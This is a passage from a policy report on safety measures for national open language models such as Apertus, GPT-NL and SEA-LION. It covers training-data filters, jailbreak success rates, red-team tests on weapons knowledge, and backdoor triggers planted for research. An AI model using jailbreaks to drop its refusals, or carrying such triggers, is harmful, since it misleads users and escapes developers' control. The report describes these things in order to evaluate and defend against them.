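EPFL and ETH Zurich lead the project with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre, which granted it time on its Alps supercomputer. Researchers from several other Swiss universities contributed. Two of the project's advisers, from the law firm Vischer, have written a legal assessment of AI training data under Swiss law. In its 2025 technical report, the Swiss AI Initiative estimates that the main training run of the larger model took about 6 million chip-hours, on up to 4,096 chips at once. The run used 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk.

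The closest thing Apertus has to a safety mandate is its builders' publicly stated aims. Martin Jaggi, an EPFL professor on the Swiss AI Initiative's steering committee, presented Apertus at its launch as a blueprint for a "trustworthy, sovereign, and inclusive" model. In Swisscom's (2025) launch announcement, technical lead Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich named multilingualism, transparency and compliance as its design principles. "Trustworthy" could include safety, but both statements describe purposes, like the adjectives in California's CalCompute law. "Compliance" mostly refers to how the team obtained and used text.

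The first release, on 2 September 2025, came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Each size had a base version, which continues a text, and an "Instruct" version with further training for conversation. Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models, followed in June 2026, and Apertus 1.5 on 24 July. According to CSCS (2026), version 1.5 can also handle images and audio, and is better at reasoning and using software tools. The 2025 technical report covers only the first release, so its safety results do not apply to these new abilities.

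### Filtering the training data

The team started with public collections of web pages in more than 1,800 languages. Before training, it removed some kinds of personal data, some toxic text, and text from websites that had opted out of AI training.

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. AI developers who respect these files usually apply the rules in force on the day of collection, which does not help an owner who objected later. The team applied the objections retroactively:

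1. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed, and selected the top million in English and the top million in other languages.
2. It fetched each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. If the file blocked any of the AI crawlers on the team's list, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, the team deleted the site's text from collections going back to 2013.

A newspaper that first blocked GPTBot in 2024 would therefore have had its 2014 articles removed too. This step removed about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the rest. It missed sites outside the two lists and sites that objected after January 2025. If the team could not find a robots.txt file, it treated the text as free to use. Only whoever runs a website can opt out this way, so an author could not use the method to remove copies of an essay that other people had posted elsewhere.

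To remove personal data, the team used software that searched for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers and replaced them with neutral markers. This removes very little text but leaves a lot of private information behind. If a page gave a patient's name, home address, diagnosis and email address, the software would remove only the email address. The team did not apply this step to mathematics and code because it produced too many false alarms there.

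The team trained classifiers to detect toxic text in nine languages, using labelled examples of violence, abuse and bias based on race, gender, religion or disability. It then deleted the highest-scoring 5 per cent of documents in each of those languages. A fixed percentage removes harmless pages from a clean collection and leaves toxic ones in a bad collection. The team also exempted collections that others had already selected for educational value, including the main English web collections in three of the five stages of training. The other 1,800 or so languages had no toxicity classifier.

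The three filters do not target dangerous technical knowledge. A calm, accurate article on growing a pathogen could score low for toxicity and high for educational value. This gap is important because the team argues that protection for an open model has to begin with the training data. That argument is sound, and it supports adding a filter for hazardous biology and chemistry, which the team's published procedure does not have.

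The team also checked the licences of the examples it used in later training, and excluded any with restrictive or unclear terms. In a trial with the 8-billion-parameter model, this cut the score on a strict version of a general knowledge test from 51.3 to 25.3 per cent. Everyday safety apparently suffered too, as the score for recognising subtly toxic language fell from 64.2 to 59.8 per cent, though one measure of truthfulness rose from 48.6 to 51.8. The team accepted the overall loss of ability for the sake of responsible open development.

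### The Goldfish objective

Even lawfully collected text can cause trouble if a model repeats it word for word, because the passage may be private or under copyright. In ordinary training, the computer scores the model on how well it predicts every token. The Goldfish objective leaves a fixed share of tokens out of the score, so the model gets no correction on them. The formula is

L(θ) = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

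Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and P is the probability that the model, with weights θ, assigns to that token given the earlier ones. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts towards the loss, L, and 0 if it is excluded. |G| is the number of tokens that count. Training adjusts the weights to reduce L. Apertus's training excluded one token in 50 from the loss, or about 0.3 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens.

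Suppose the model reads "The key is under the mat" and gives the six words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.1. The ordinary loss is the average of −log P over all six words, which is 1.23. If the Goldfish objective leaves out "mat", the loss is the average over the other five, which is 1.02. Training on this sentence makes the first five words more likely but does not directly teach the model to finish with "mat". Later, the model has to guess that word from what it has learned elsewhere about where people leave keys.

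Apertus chooses which tokens to hide using a hash, a calculation on the 50 tokens before each position. Identical text always gives the same result, so the same tokens stay hidden however often a passage appears. If the choice were random each time, the model would eventually train on every token of a passage that appeared often.

A few gaps can make long passages very hard to recite. Imagine that a model has memorised a 500-token passage so well that it gives every trained token a probability of 0.999. After ordinary training, its chance of reproducing the whole passage is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. With Goldfish, about ten tokens are gaps. If the model has a 50 per cent chance of guessing each one, its overall chance falls to

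0.999⁴⁹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006,

or about 0.06 per cent. If the gaps are easy and it has a 95 per cent chance at each, it still succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024), which introduced the method, gives a similar calculation for a passage of only 16 tokens. With much heavier masking than in Apertus, the chance of exact recall falls from 98.41 to 75.26 per cent.

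Short secrets get much less protection. If a phone number takes up ten tokens, the chance that none of them is hidden is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. The personal-data filter's patterns do not cover phone numbers either.

To measure the effect, the team planted passages from old books in the training data and repeated them up to 128 times. It then gave the finished models the start of each passage and compared their next 500 tokens with the original using Rouge-L, which is roughly the share of the original's tokens that the model reproduces in the right order. The repetition had almost no effect. When the 70-billion-parameter model always chose its most likely next token, it scored 0.178 on passages the team had not planted and 0.188 on those it had repeated 128 times.

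The cleanest comparison would be a second 70-billion model trained without Goldfish, but that would have been very expensive. Members of the Apertus team compared smaller models in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025). After 128 repetitions, an ordinary 8-billion model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4. *Democratizing AI* (2025), a separate study, tested Goldfish on models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights. Exact recall fell to about the level for text outside the experiment's training set, although that study hid half the tokens. Goldfish seems to reduce a model's ability little, if at all. In the Apertus team's trials, the Goldfish models did about as well as ordinary ones on standard tests, and the 8-billion version did slightly better on most of them.

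The method failed on 22 of the 10,672 planted passages, where Rouge-L reached 0.7 or more. All 22 came from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, which also appear many times elsewhere on the web. Copies often have different line breaks, and a difference of one token changes the hash. The method may therefore hide different tokens in each copy, and the model can learn the whole text by combining the copies. The same could happen with a leaked private letter that many websites had copied with small changes.

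Goldfish is also designed only to prevent recitation. A model trained with it can still learn the facts in a passage and explain them in its own words, which is useful if the passage is about history but worrying if it explains how to make a nerve agent.

### Instructions, preferences and the Swiss AI Charter

To turn the base model into an assistant, the team first trained it on about four million examples of requests with suitable answers. Most covered general conversation, mathematics, code and languages, including Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages. One set of about 47,000 examples combined ordinary chat with safety, and 226 examples covered the Swiss AI Charter, the team's principles for how the model should behave.

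The next stage taught the model to prefer some answers to others. Apertus and five other open-weight models wrote answers to about 450,000 prompts, and another model scored them. The training method compared each answer with ten that Apertus had written to the same prompt. If an answer scored at least as well as eight of the ten, its rank r was 0.8. The method then set a target for how much more or less likely Apertus should become to give that answer:

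log(new probability ÷ old probability) = r/b − log[b(e^(1/b) − 1)].

The number b, about 0.03 on average, limits how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. At that value, the target probability for an answer that matches or beats all ten (r = 1) is about 33 times its old probability, while the target for an answer with r = 0.8 is about one twenty-fourth of its old probability. Training moves the model towards these targets but may not reach them. The method still favours answers near the top, so the choice of judge matters a lot.

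The team rated answers to controversial and uncontroversial prompts differently. To separate the two, it had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, pick out prompts on which people's answers would depend on their ideology. The sorting method it chose agreed with human labels 73 per cent of the time, though the volunteers who did the labelling were unanimous on only 52 per cent of the prompts. For about 380,000 uncontroversial prompts, a ready-made scoring model rated the answers for general quality. For about 73,000 controversial ones, Qwen3-32B received the full text of the Charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the principles.

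The team based the Charter's 11 articles on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity. The articles cover accuracy, privacy, fairness and the limits of professional advice, among other subjects. Article 4 calls for protecting people's safety and refusing harmful requests. Article 10 addresses the severe risk of losing human control by requiring humans to keep ultimate control and ruling out "any form of self-preservation or power-seeking" by the system.

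The team then asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article. About 88 per cent of them passed an attention check. Excluding neutral answers, agreement ranged from 92.6 to 99.4 per cent, and 91.3 per cent of respondents said chatbots should always follow the article on preventing harm.

These results are encouraging but easy to get, since few people oppose accuracy or safety in general. The respondents were also judging articles the team had already written, so the survey shows little about what they would have included themselves. A second task, ranking the articles, was more informative. Respondents put verified facts and sound reasoning first, and also ranked human control and preventing harm highly. The team plans to invite wider participation in future versions.

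The Charter had limited influence on dangerous requests because the team sorted prompts by ideological controversy, not by danger. A question about immigration would go to the judge that applied the Charter, but a technical question about making a toxin could easily count as uncontroversial. The general scoring model would then rate the answers without applying the Charter's article on preventing harm.

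The team's check on the Charter judge has a similar weakness. The team had Qwen3-32B make good answers worse step by step, for example by adding factual errors, bad logic or typos, and tested whether the judge noticed. This is good evidence that the judge can recognise poor quality, but weak evidence that it can tell a neutral answer from a partisan one, or a safe answer from a dangerous one.

The team also put a summary of the Charter into its recommended system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. Anyone who runs their own copy of Apertus can delete the summary.

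### Scores on standard safety tests

The team ran several public tests on the Instruct models and compared the results with those of other open models. HarmBench consists of harmful requests on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime and harassment, and its score is the percentage of attempts that get a harmful answer. Some attempts ask directly, while others use "jailbreaks", prompts people have written to trick a model into dropping its refusals. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes when answering questions, and ToxiGen tests whether it can recognise subtly toxic language.

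OLMo 2, from the American non-profit Ai2, and the European EuroLLM are the two comparison models in the table that are fully open, like Apertus. Meta and Alibaba have released the weights of Llama and Qwen but have not disclosed the training data.

| Model | HarmBench, overall (lower is better) | Direct requests (lower is better) | Jailbreaks (lower is better) | BBQ (higher is better) | ToxiGen (higher is better) |
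|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 | 67.4 | 70.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 35.2 | 16.2 | 39.0 | 63.9 | 80.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 22.5 | 9.7 | 25.1 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 66.3 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 | 72.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 | 70.8 | 86.2 |

The larger Apertus model usually refuses plain harmful requests, and does so more reliably than Llama. But more than a third of jailbreak attempts against it succeed, about four times the rate for EuroLLM. Apertus and EuroLLM are both fully open, so openness alone does not explain the difference. Apertus does somewhat worse on stereotypes than most other models in the table, and its larger version is the weakest of them all at recognising toxic language.

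The team chose not to make Apertus resist jailbreaks. It leaves that to the filters of whoever runs the model, since retraining can remove the refusals anyway. It also didn't want a model that refused too often to be useful. The retraining argument holds for skilled attackers, but retraining takes some expertise and computing power, while anyone can paste a jailbreak into a chatbot. Better resistance would still deter some less determined people, especially on services with weak filters.

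In ordinary use, Apertus produced very little toxic text, with only 0.2 per cent of its answers counted as toxic on a shortened version of RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test. Most of the other models also scored below 2 per cent, so the test hardly distinguishes between them. The team changed the selection of prompts and the software that judges the answers, so the results are not comparable with other published scores.

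Most safety tests are in English, which is a serious limitation for a model trained on more than 1,800 languages. The team therefore used LinguaSafe, which covers 12 languages and includes questions that test whether a model can pick out unsafe prompts. The larger model's scores, weighted by the severity of the harm, ranged from about 38 to 58, where lower is better. Differences between languages were fairly small; on crime, for example, the model scored 39.1 in English and 44.0 in Korean. These results give some reassurance about the 12 languages but little evidence about the many smaller ones.

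Automated judges can also miss harmful text in languages other than English. The team showed this with OpenAI's moderation tool, which did not flag a threat in Portuguese. When Apertus translated the threat into English as asked, the tool's violence score rose by 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the meaning had hardly changed. An evaluator who relied on such a tool could judge a model safe because the tool had missed harmful output.

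### Tests for weapons and other severe risks

The team tested for severe risks by hand. It used a jailbreak to remove the models' refusals before testing them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. This was a sensible design for an open model, because it tested what information the models could provide instead of whether they would refuse.

The testers asked for instructions for making such weapons from household materials. The models produced fragments containing worrying ingredients that would look credible to the general public. The testers judged none complete and specific enough to be more useful than sources that are quick to find. They also showed the models instructions that experts recognise as dangerous and asked what would result. The models gave general safety warnings but never identified a possible weapon.

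The team took that failure as a sign that Apertus contained too little knowledge to help an attacker much. It also means a chatbot built on Apertus might not detect when a user is assembling a weapon.

The published account describes these results only in words. It omits how many prompts the testers tried and what result would have stopped the release. Keeping the prompts secret would be reasonable, but publishing the number of tests and the standard for passing would not help an attacker. The tests also concentrated on improvised weapons, so they don't show whether Apertus could help a trained biologist with a difficult step.

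A better reason to think the first Apertus posed little severe risk is its weakness in science. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each, the larger model scored 30.6 per cent, when guessing would give about 25. Llama 3.3 70B scored 59.6. A person who wanted expert help with a pathogen would have had better open models to choose from. This protection could weaken as later versions improve. CSCS's announcement of version 1.5 describes better reasoning and tool use but gives no safety results.

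Using the same approach, the testers found that Apertus gave no advice on military tactics that was detailed or useful enough. They also checked whether it could write convincing disinformation in less common languages. Software identified the text as machine-written, and in the rarest languages people could spot it from its mistakes.

The most worrying result concerned medical misinformation, such as false claims about drinking bleach. Apertus generally did not confirm such claims, but it was less reliable in languages with little training data. The team said this needed more systematic work, and released Apertus because it still did much better than other open-weight models.

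The manual tests did not cover the severe risks of cyberattack or loss of human control. HarmBench includes requests for help with cybercrime, but it does not test whether a model can break into a computer. The team also did not report testing the Charter's clause against power-seeking. That clause will matter more if people use Apertus 1.5 to run other software, because a system that can act has more ways to escape control than one that only answers questions.

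The team found no reason to delay the release. It had chosen the tests, run them and judged the results itself. A developer has to do much of this work, but nobody outside the team had a stated role in deciding whether the results were good enough.

### What compliance and openness contribute

The Swiss AI Initiative designed Apertus to comply with the data provisions of the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 its website, *APERTVS.ai*, presented the opt-out, privacy and memorisation measures under the heading "Compliant at Scale". By November the initiative had changed the heading to "Responsible at Scale". None of these measures would stop a fraudster from using Apertus to write a fake message from a bank.

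Openness contributes more to safety, though mainly by helping researchers. Because the team published its data and intermediate versions of the model, outsiders can trace a fault back to the stage of training where it began. The team also planted some harmless faults for them to study, including false facts about Pokémon and a trigger phrase meant to make the model answer English questions in German. Researchers can now examine whether such faults survive later training, and so learn something about how an attacker might corrupt a model through its data.

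Independent testers can also repeat the safety tests because the team published the software for running them. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted the technical report in April 2026. Acceptance means expert reviewers found the research sound, but they don't normally rerun the tests.

The developers of Apertus warn that its first release may invent facts, produce toxic output, lapse into repetitive or meaningless text, and behave unsafely in other ways. They advise people to deploy it only after adapting it extensively to the intended use and testing it further. The permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) describes, does not require this.

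How much testing an organisation needs depends on how it uses the model. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, and Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses it to search transcripts of the cantonal parliament. For them, a mistranslated rule or a quotation attributed to the wrong politician is a more likely problem than the model helping someone make a weapon, but the tests above don't measure either kind of error. The developers collect reports of bad answers on a public website. In September 2026 they began working with Proton, which will give them voluntary feedback from users of its AI assistant Lumo, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Such reports can reveal ordinary mistakes, but people who get help with a crime are unlikely to report the answer.

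CSCS is in a good position to ask for more safety measures before the next release, because the team depends on CSCS's supercomputer. It could make the next grant of computing time conditional on tests of whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, with a published standard for passing. It could also give an expert from outside the project the power to delay publication of the weights.

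## Other national models: testing, release and responsibility afterwards

The Apertus team published its model's weights, data and test results together, but builders of other public models have made different choices. The Netherlands trained a model from scratch and keeps track of who has it. Singapore adapts Chinese and American models and lets anyone download its versions, while South Korea pays companies to compete.

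### What funders required and what builders tested

**The Netherlands.** TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, is building GPT-NL with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. The model has 26 billion parameters, and the project has a public budget of €13.5 million. According to TNO's *GPT‑NL*, the team removes or anonymises personal data before training and excludes confidential and harmful content. The team started from scratch to avoid inheriting private data or copyright problems from an existing model.

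Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that the subsidy requires the project to recover its running costs, so the team charges for access to the weights. No published safety condition on the subsidy has been found.

GPT-NL's best-documented safety work is on privacy. The team published a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to people whose data a system handles. European law often requires such a study but not its publication. Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026) reports that the team also says the French privacy regulator, CNIL, adjusted its guidance in light of the project's experience. If so, this is an example of what advocates of public AI predicted, that building public models would teach regulators how to oversee private ones. The evidence is the team's own account, given to a campaign group that had awarded it a prize.

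There is much less evidence about how the model behaves. Before training ended, the team planned extensive tests of the model's guardrails, according to the Dutch technology site IO+, but no published results have been found. In a presentation, GPT-NL (2026) describes the model as fully compliant with the EU's AI Act, privacy law and copyright, but a model that meets all those rules on data could still give a citizen the wrong advice about a debt.

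That sort of mistake is the most likely harm in GPT-NL's first pilots, which began in February 2026. One involves Gem, a chatbot that nearly 30 Dutch municipalities use and that handled almost 70,000 conversations in 2024. Another helps officials write clearer letters about subjects such as debts and benefits. TNO staff install the model on each customer's own machines and test it there for three to six months. This testing may be more useful than a general safety score for finding ordinary errors, because the testers can ask the questions that residents ask. It would not reveal much about deliberate misuse.

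Singapore's SEA-LION is one of two language models in a S$70 million national programme, according to the minister Tan's *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (2025). Its developer, AI Singapore, takes open-weight models and trains them further on Southeast Asian languages. In 2025 it switched from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen for its then-latest version (TechNode, *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). Version 5, released in November 2026, includes models based on Qwen, Nemotron and Gemma, according to LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*.

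AI Singapore released *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT* in May 2026. The model's public notes say it "has not been aligned for safety", tell developers to do their own safety training, and disclaim all liability. AI Singapore did not test the model against hostile prompts. Its evaluation included "toxicity detection", which measures whether a model recognises toxic text, not how often it produces any.

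The model probably still refuses some dangerous requests, since AI Singapore started from a finished Alibaba model. But further training can accidentally weaken refusals, even when the new examples are harmless. AI Singapore's notes don't show how many of the original safeguards remain.

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, which has companies compete to build a national model, has shown that a funder can enforce a condition. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud for failing to meet the project's "sovereignty" requirement, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). The problem was the weights in the model's encoder, a component that turns input such as images into numbers the rest of the model can use.

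Safety counted only as part of a score in the same evaluation. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that one set of state benchmarks, worth 10 points, covered mathematics, reasoning, long texts, reliability and safety. Another 20 points came from 13 widely used tests. SK Telecom and LG AI Research shared the top score of 9.2 on the state benchmarks. A company could apparently make up for a poor safety result with a good mathematics result, but it could not make up for using the wrong encoder.

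South Korea also has an AI Safety Institute, which had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, all of them after release. The country has no legal or institutional channel for giving the institute a model earlier, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). Britain's institute, by contrast, received an OpenAI model before launch and had it attack a simulated company network with 32 stages. In two of ten attempts, the model completed an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

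The Korean institute's first published evaluation covered Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the technology company Kakao. The model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on several safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both rivals dated from mid-2024, so they were fairly easy to beat by December 2025.

The table distinguishes duties that do not exist from points on which no public document was found. A private grant agreement could still cover those points.

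| Project | What the funder required | Safety tests before release | Licence and limits on use | Who handles later faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NL | Recovery of running costs; safety terms: no document found | Guardrail tests planned; results: no document found | Controlled licence, with weights on request | TNO can notify licence holders, but does not retrain on demand |
| Qwen-SEA-LION v4.5 | Safety terms: no document found | No adversarial testing | MIT licence, which allows almost any use | Users and developers; AI Singapore disclaims liability |
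| South Korea's national models | Sovereignty; scores on benchmarks that include safety | State benchmarks in the competition; testing by the safety institute not required | Each company chooses its own | No document found |

### Testing filters in Southeast Asian languages

AI Singapore has done more for safety than is apparent from the notes on its main model. It worked with researchers at Google and the Thai institute VISTEC to build a test and a filter for languages that most safety work neglects. The filter is a safeguard model, a separate model that classifies a user's prompt, the chatbot's answer or both as safe or harmful.

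Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested 20 models that can do this job. Their benchmark has 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven regional languages, and they assembled it in three ways:

- For general harms, they took 600 examples from English safety tests. Software produced a first translation, which fluent speakers then corrected and made more natural.
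- For local subjects, native speakers chose 1,338 topics, such as customs and taboos, and wrote a safe and an unsafe prompt about each.
- For harmful content, they collected things people should not do in each country and asked a model to encourage them, explain them or present them as good behaviour.

They scored each filter by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. A stricter setting usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area combines the results at every setting into one number, with 100 as a perfect score.

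On average, the models scored 5.4 to 6.1 points lower on prompts in the regional languages than on the same prompts in English. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores. The drop varied widely between models. On the prompts about local subjects, Meta's LlamaGuard-4 scored 94.6 in English and 84.7 in the regional languages, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 98.9 and 98.1.

Scores were much lower on the requests for harmful local content, even in English, where LlamaGuard-4 got only 46.0. Part of this drop comes from the scoring method, which would give a filter that guessed at random a score of roughly the share of harmful texts in the set. This set contained many borderline prompts that the researchers counted as safe. The comparison between languages is more reliable because it uses the same prompts.

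Those borderline cases are a harder problem than translation. Four people labelled each item in this part of the benchmark, and they disagreed more about cultural subjects than general ones. For example, criticism of Thailand's royal family seemed safe to some and unsafe to others. The researchers marked items without a clear majority as "sensitive". Their instructions defined text as safe if it fits a country's traditions and regulations. This definition helps a filter catch insults that an American company would miss, but it could lead a government's chatbot to block legitimate criticism of the government. Someone outside the service should be able to see and challenge the list of forbidden subjects.

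The same group then built a filter. Writing enough examples by hand would have taken far too long, so Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, used language models to generate them:

1. One model wrote guidelines for a given country, topic and level of harm.
2. A SEA-LION model used them to write prompts, taking the part of a person of a certain age, sex and country. Four models wrote answers.
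3. A model judged each text ten times on a five-step scale, from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful.
4. Other checks removed examples that did not fit the requested country or level of harm.

The harm score in the third step is the average of the ten judgments. A text scores as safe below 0.33, harmful above 0.66 and sensitive in between. Suppose five judgments are 0.5, three are 0.75 and two are 1. The score is

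(5 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.75 + 2 × 1) ÷ 10 = 0.675,

which makes the text harmful. If one of the two highest judgments had been 0.5, the score would have been 0.625 and the text would have counted as sensitive. Repeating the judgment reveals this kind of uncertainty, which a single confident answer would hide.

The researchers also discarded examples that a crude word-counting program could label with confidence. In artificial data, safe prompts are often questions and harmful ones are often commands, so a filter can learn to tell questions from commands without learning anything about harm. After this step, 870,000 examples per language remained.

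Thirty-two native speakers checked 100 examples each. They rated 79.51 per cent as good and 12.25 per cent as awkwardly written but correctly labelled. The remaining 8.24 per cent were both badly written and wrongly labelled. If that rate holds throughout, each language has about 72,000 bad examples on average, and Burmese has more, because most of the faults were in the Burmese examples.

In the cultural tests, the largest version of SEA-Guard scored 79.5 on prompts and 75.2 on answers, compared with 75.1 and 55.2 for Google's ShieldGemma. SEA-Guard's results also varied by less than one point between languages. These are good results, especially on answers, the last point at which a filter can block harmful content. But the researchers made the cultural benchmark themselves, so a test by another group would be stronger evidence. AI Singapore released a second generation of filters in October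 2026.

A filter of this kind can block a request for a bomb recipe in Burmese, but its scores don't measure whether the chatbot behind it could produce such a recipe.

### What releasing the weights changes

AI Singapore's users can download the filter along with the language model, but they are not required to run it. As with Apertus, they can also remove the model's own safeguards, and AI Singapore cannot recall their copies.

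Safeguards can also be lost when someone modifies a model without any bad intent. AI Singapore, a public body, adapted another public body's model, the smaller Apertus, to improve its command of regional languages. Featherless AI's *Apertus SEA LION v4 8B IT*, a hosting company's summary, warns that this version has not been aligned for safety. The safety scores that the Swiss team published for the original model no longer apply to it. Someone would have to test the new version, but the open licence doesn't require anyone to do so.

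The usual reply is that a release matters only if it gives people something they could not already get. In August 2026, Alibaba reported that its Qwen3.8-Max scored about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5, and sometimes better, and it planned to publish the weights within days, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba releases AI model with performance rivalling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). GPT-NL is far weaker. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* reports that in provisional tests it scored barely above chance on factual knowledge in Dutch, and that the smaller Apertus model beat it on all four benchmarks. TNO still planned further training, but that rarely changes such scores dramatically. GPT-NL, like the first Apertus, is probably too weak to add much severe risk.

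This is a convincing argument for weak models. It also holds fairly well for SEA-LION's knowledge of science, most of which comes from Qwen models that anyone can already download. It is less convincing for the fluency that AI Singapore adds in languages such as Burmese, Thai and Tamil. A fraudster or propagandist could use that fluency, and general-purpose filters are weakest in some of the same languages. A sensible test before release would therefore concentrate on the new abilities, for example by checking whether the model writes more persuasive scams in Burmese than the model it came from. That would cost much less than a full set of severe-risk tests.

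The argument would also be weaker if a national model were nearly as capable as the most advanced models. Testing before release would matter most in that case, but the White House and AI companies discussed exempting open-weight models from a proposed American scheme for pre-release testing.

Outsiders can do more, however, with a model they can inspect. GPT-NL illustrates the drawback of keeping weights private. In mid-2026 the public could not try it, and nobody with access had described its performance on the record. Outsiders got a clearer picture only after Edwin Rijgersberg, a former project leader at the forensic institute, analysed figures that TNO had placed in a technical document. They could immediately compare GPT-NL with Apertus because Apertus's scores were already public.

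Open weights also allow finer measurements. Many commercial filters return only a grade, such as low, medium or high. Tasawong and colleagues could read the probabilities an open model gave to "safe" and "unsafe", and work out how it would perform at any cutoff. They also built SEA-Guard from open-weight models, two of them versions of SEA-LION. Keeping those weights private would have prevented some misuse, but also this research.

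How much outsiders can learn depends on what else the developer publishes. TNO (2026), in a report on language models for the Dutch government, describes openness as a spectrum and warns that suppliers can often choose their own labels. GPT-NL and SEA-LION are open in different ways. TNO publishes source code and much of GPT-NL's training data but controls the weights, so researchers can look for the source of a fault in the data even if they cannot run the model. AI Singapore releases SEA-LION's weights and some of the data from its own stage of training, but it did not choose the trillions of tokens used to train the underlying Qwen model, and researchers who run SEA-LION cannot trace most of what it learned.

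### Licences and later faults

A licence can keep some connection between a developer and the people who hold copies of its model. But the MIT licence lets SEA-LION's users do almost anything with the model without identifying themselves to AI Singapore. If AI Singapore found a dangerous fault, it could post a warning and a corrected version, but users might not notice them.

Lithuania's publicly funded models carry more conditions. Vytautas Magnus University's *NewGenLTU Open RAIL-M License* covers both the models and anything derived from them. Licences of this family forbid listed harmful uses and require anyone who passes on an altered model to keep the same restrictions. Companies with a reputation to protect will probably comply, but fraudsters won't, and to enforce the licence against them the licensor would have to identify them and go to court.

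TNO releases GPT-NL under a controlled licence, so it has a list of users and can tell them about changes. If a newspaper withdraws its archive from GPT-NL, TNO cannot remove the articles from a finished model, and it does not retrain on demand. It keeps paying the newspaper until the next version comes out, then tells licence holders about the replacement. TNO could handle a safety fault in the same way, and a stronger licence could require users to install the replacement by a set date.

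Even then, TNO could not see what a customer did with a copy on the customer's own machines. For some customers, this privacy is the main attraction. The forensic institute wants to search terabytes of criminal evidence, and TNO has classified documents of its own. Neither would want to send this material to an outside service.

### What a hosted service can add

A hosted service keeps the model's weights on the operator's computers and sends users only the answers. The operator can filter inputs and outputs, log requests, suspend abusive accounts, and replace a faulty model for everyone at once. It can do this even if the model's developer did no safety work, although such work would make the operator's job easier.

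Public hosting already exists in several forms. Monterie (2026) reports in *Vlam in de ai-pan bij rijksambtenaren* that Dutch civil servants have a chat tool, Vlam, which the government wants to develop into its own alternative to commercial AI services. GPT-NL's team is working on a hosted version for customers who do not want to run the model themselves, and TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) mentions outside providers as possible hosts. The non-profit Public AI Inference Utility lets the public use models from several national projects, including Apertus, through a website.

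Filters on such services must balance missing harmful prompts against blocking harmless ones. Suppose a public chatbot receives a million prompts a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 90 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will block 900 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 11 out of 12 blocked prompts are harmless. If the filter is less accurate in Tamil, the operator has to let more harmful prompts through in that language or block more harmless ones. A public service that owes its users equal treatment should measure both kinds of error in every language it offers.

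Logging also puts users' privacy at risk. Records help an operator notice that one account is sending thousands of fraudulent messages, but they may reveal users' illnesses, debts and political opinions. People have more reason to worry about who reads these records when the operator is a government. The operator could delete most records after a few weeks and require a second person's approval before anyone searches a named user's records.

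Withdrawing a model can also hurt the people who rely on it. Wolters Kluwer describes the alarm in the Netherlands in 2026 when users abruptly lost access to Anthropic's Fable, a model that no Dutch organisation controlled. A city that had downloaded an open model would have kept its service running. A public host could reduce this problem by keeping an older, tested model ready to take over and publishing the grounds on which it would switch a model off.

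Hosting protects the public most when people cannot get the weights elsewhere. If GPT-NL's weights stay under licence, an ordinary user will find it hard to avoid a filter on the hosted version. On a hosted SEA-LION, the same filter would stop careless users and casual troublemakers, but a determined user could download the model. The filter would still be worth having, because most people who use a public chatbot will never download a model, and AI Singapore has left the safety work to whoever runs SEA-LION. A government that pays for the hosting can include that work in the contract by requiring a tested filter for each language, a deadline for dealing with reported faults, and a named official who can take the model offline.

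## Proposals for public frontier laboratories with safety in their charter

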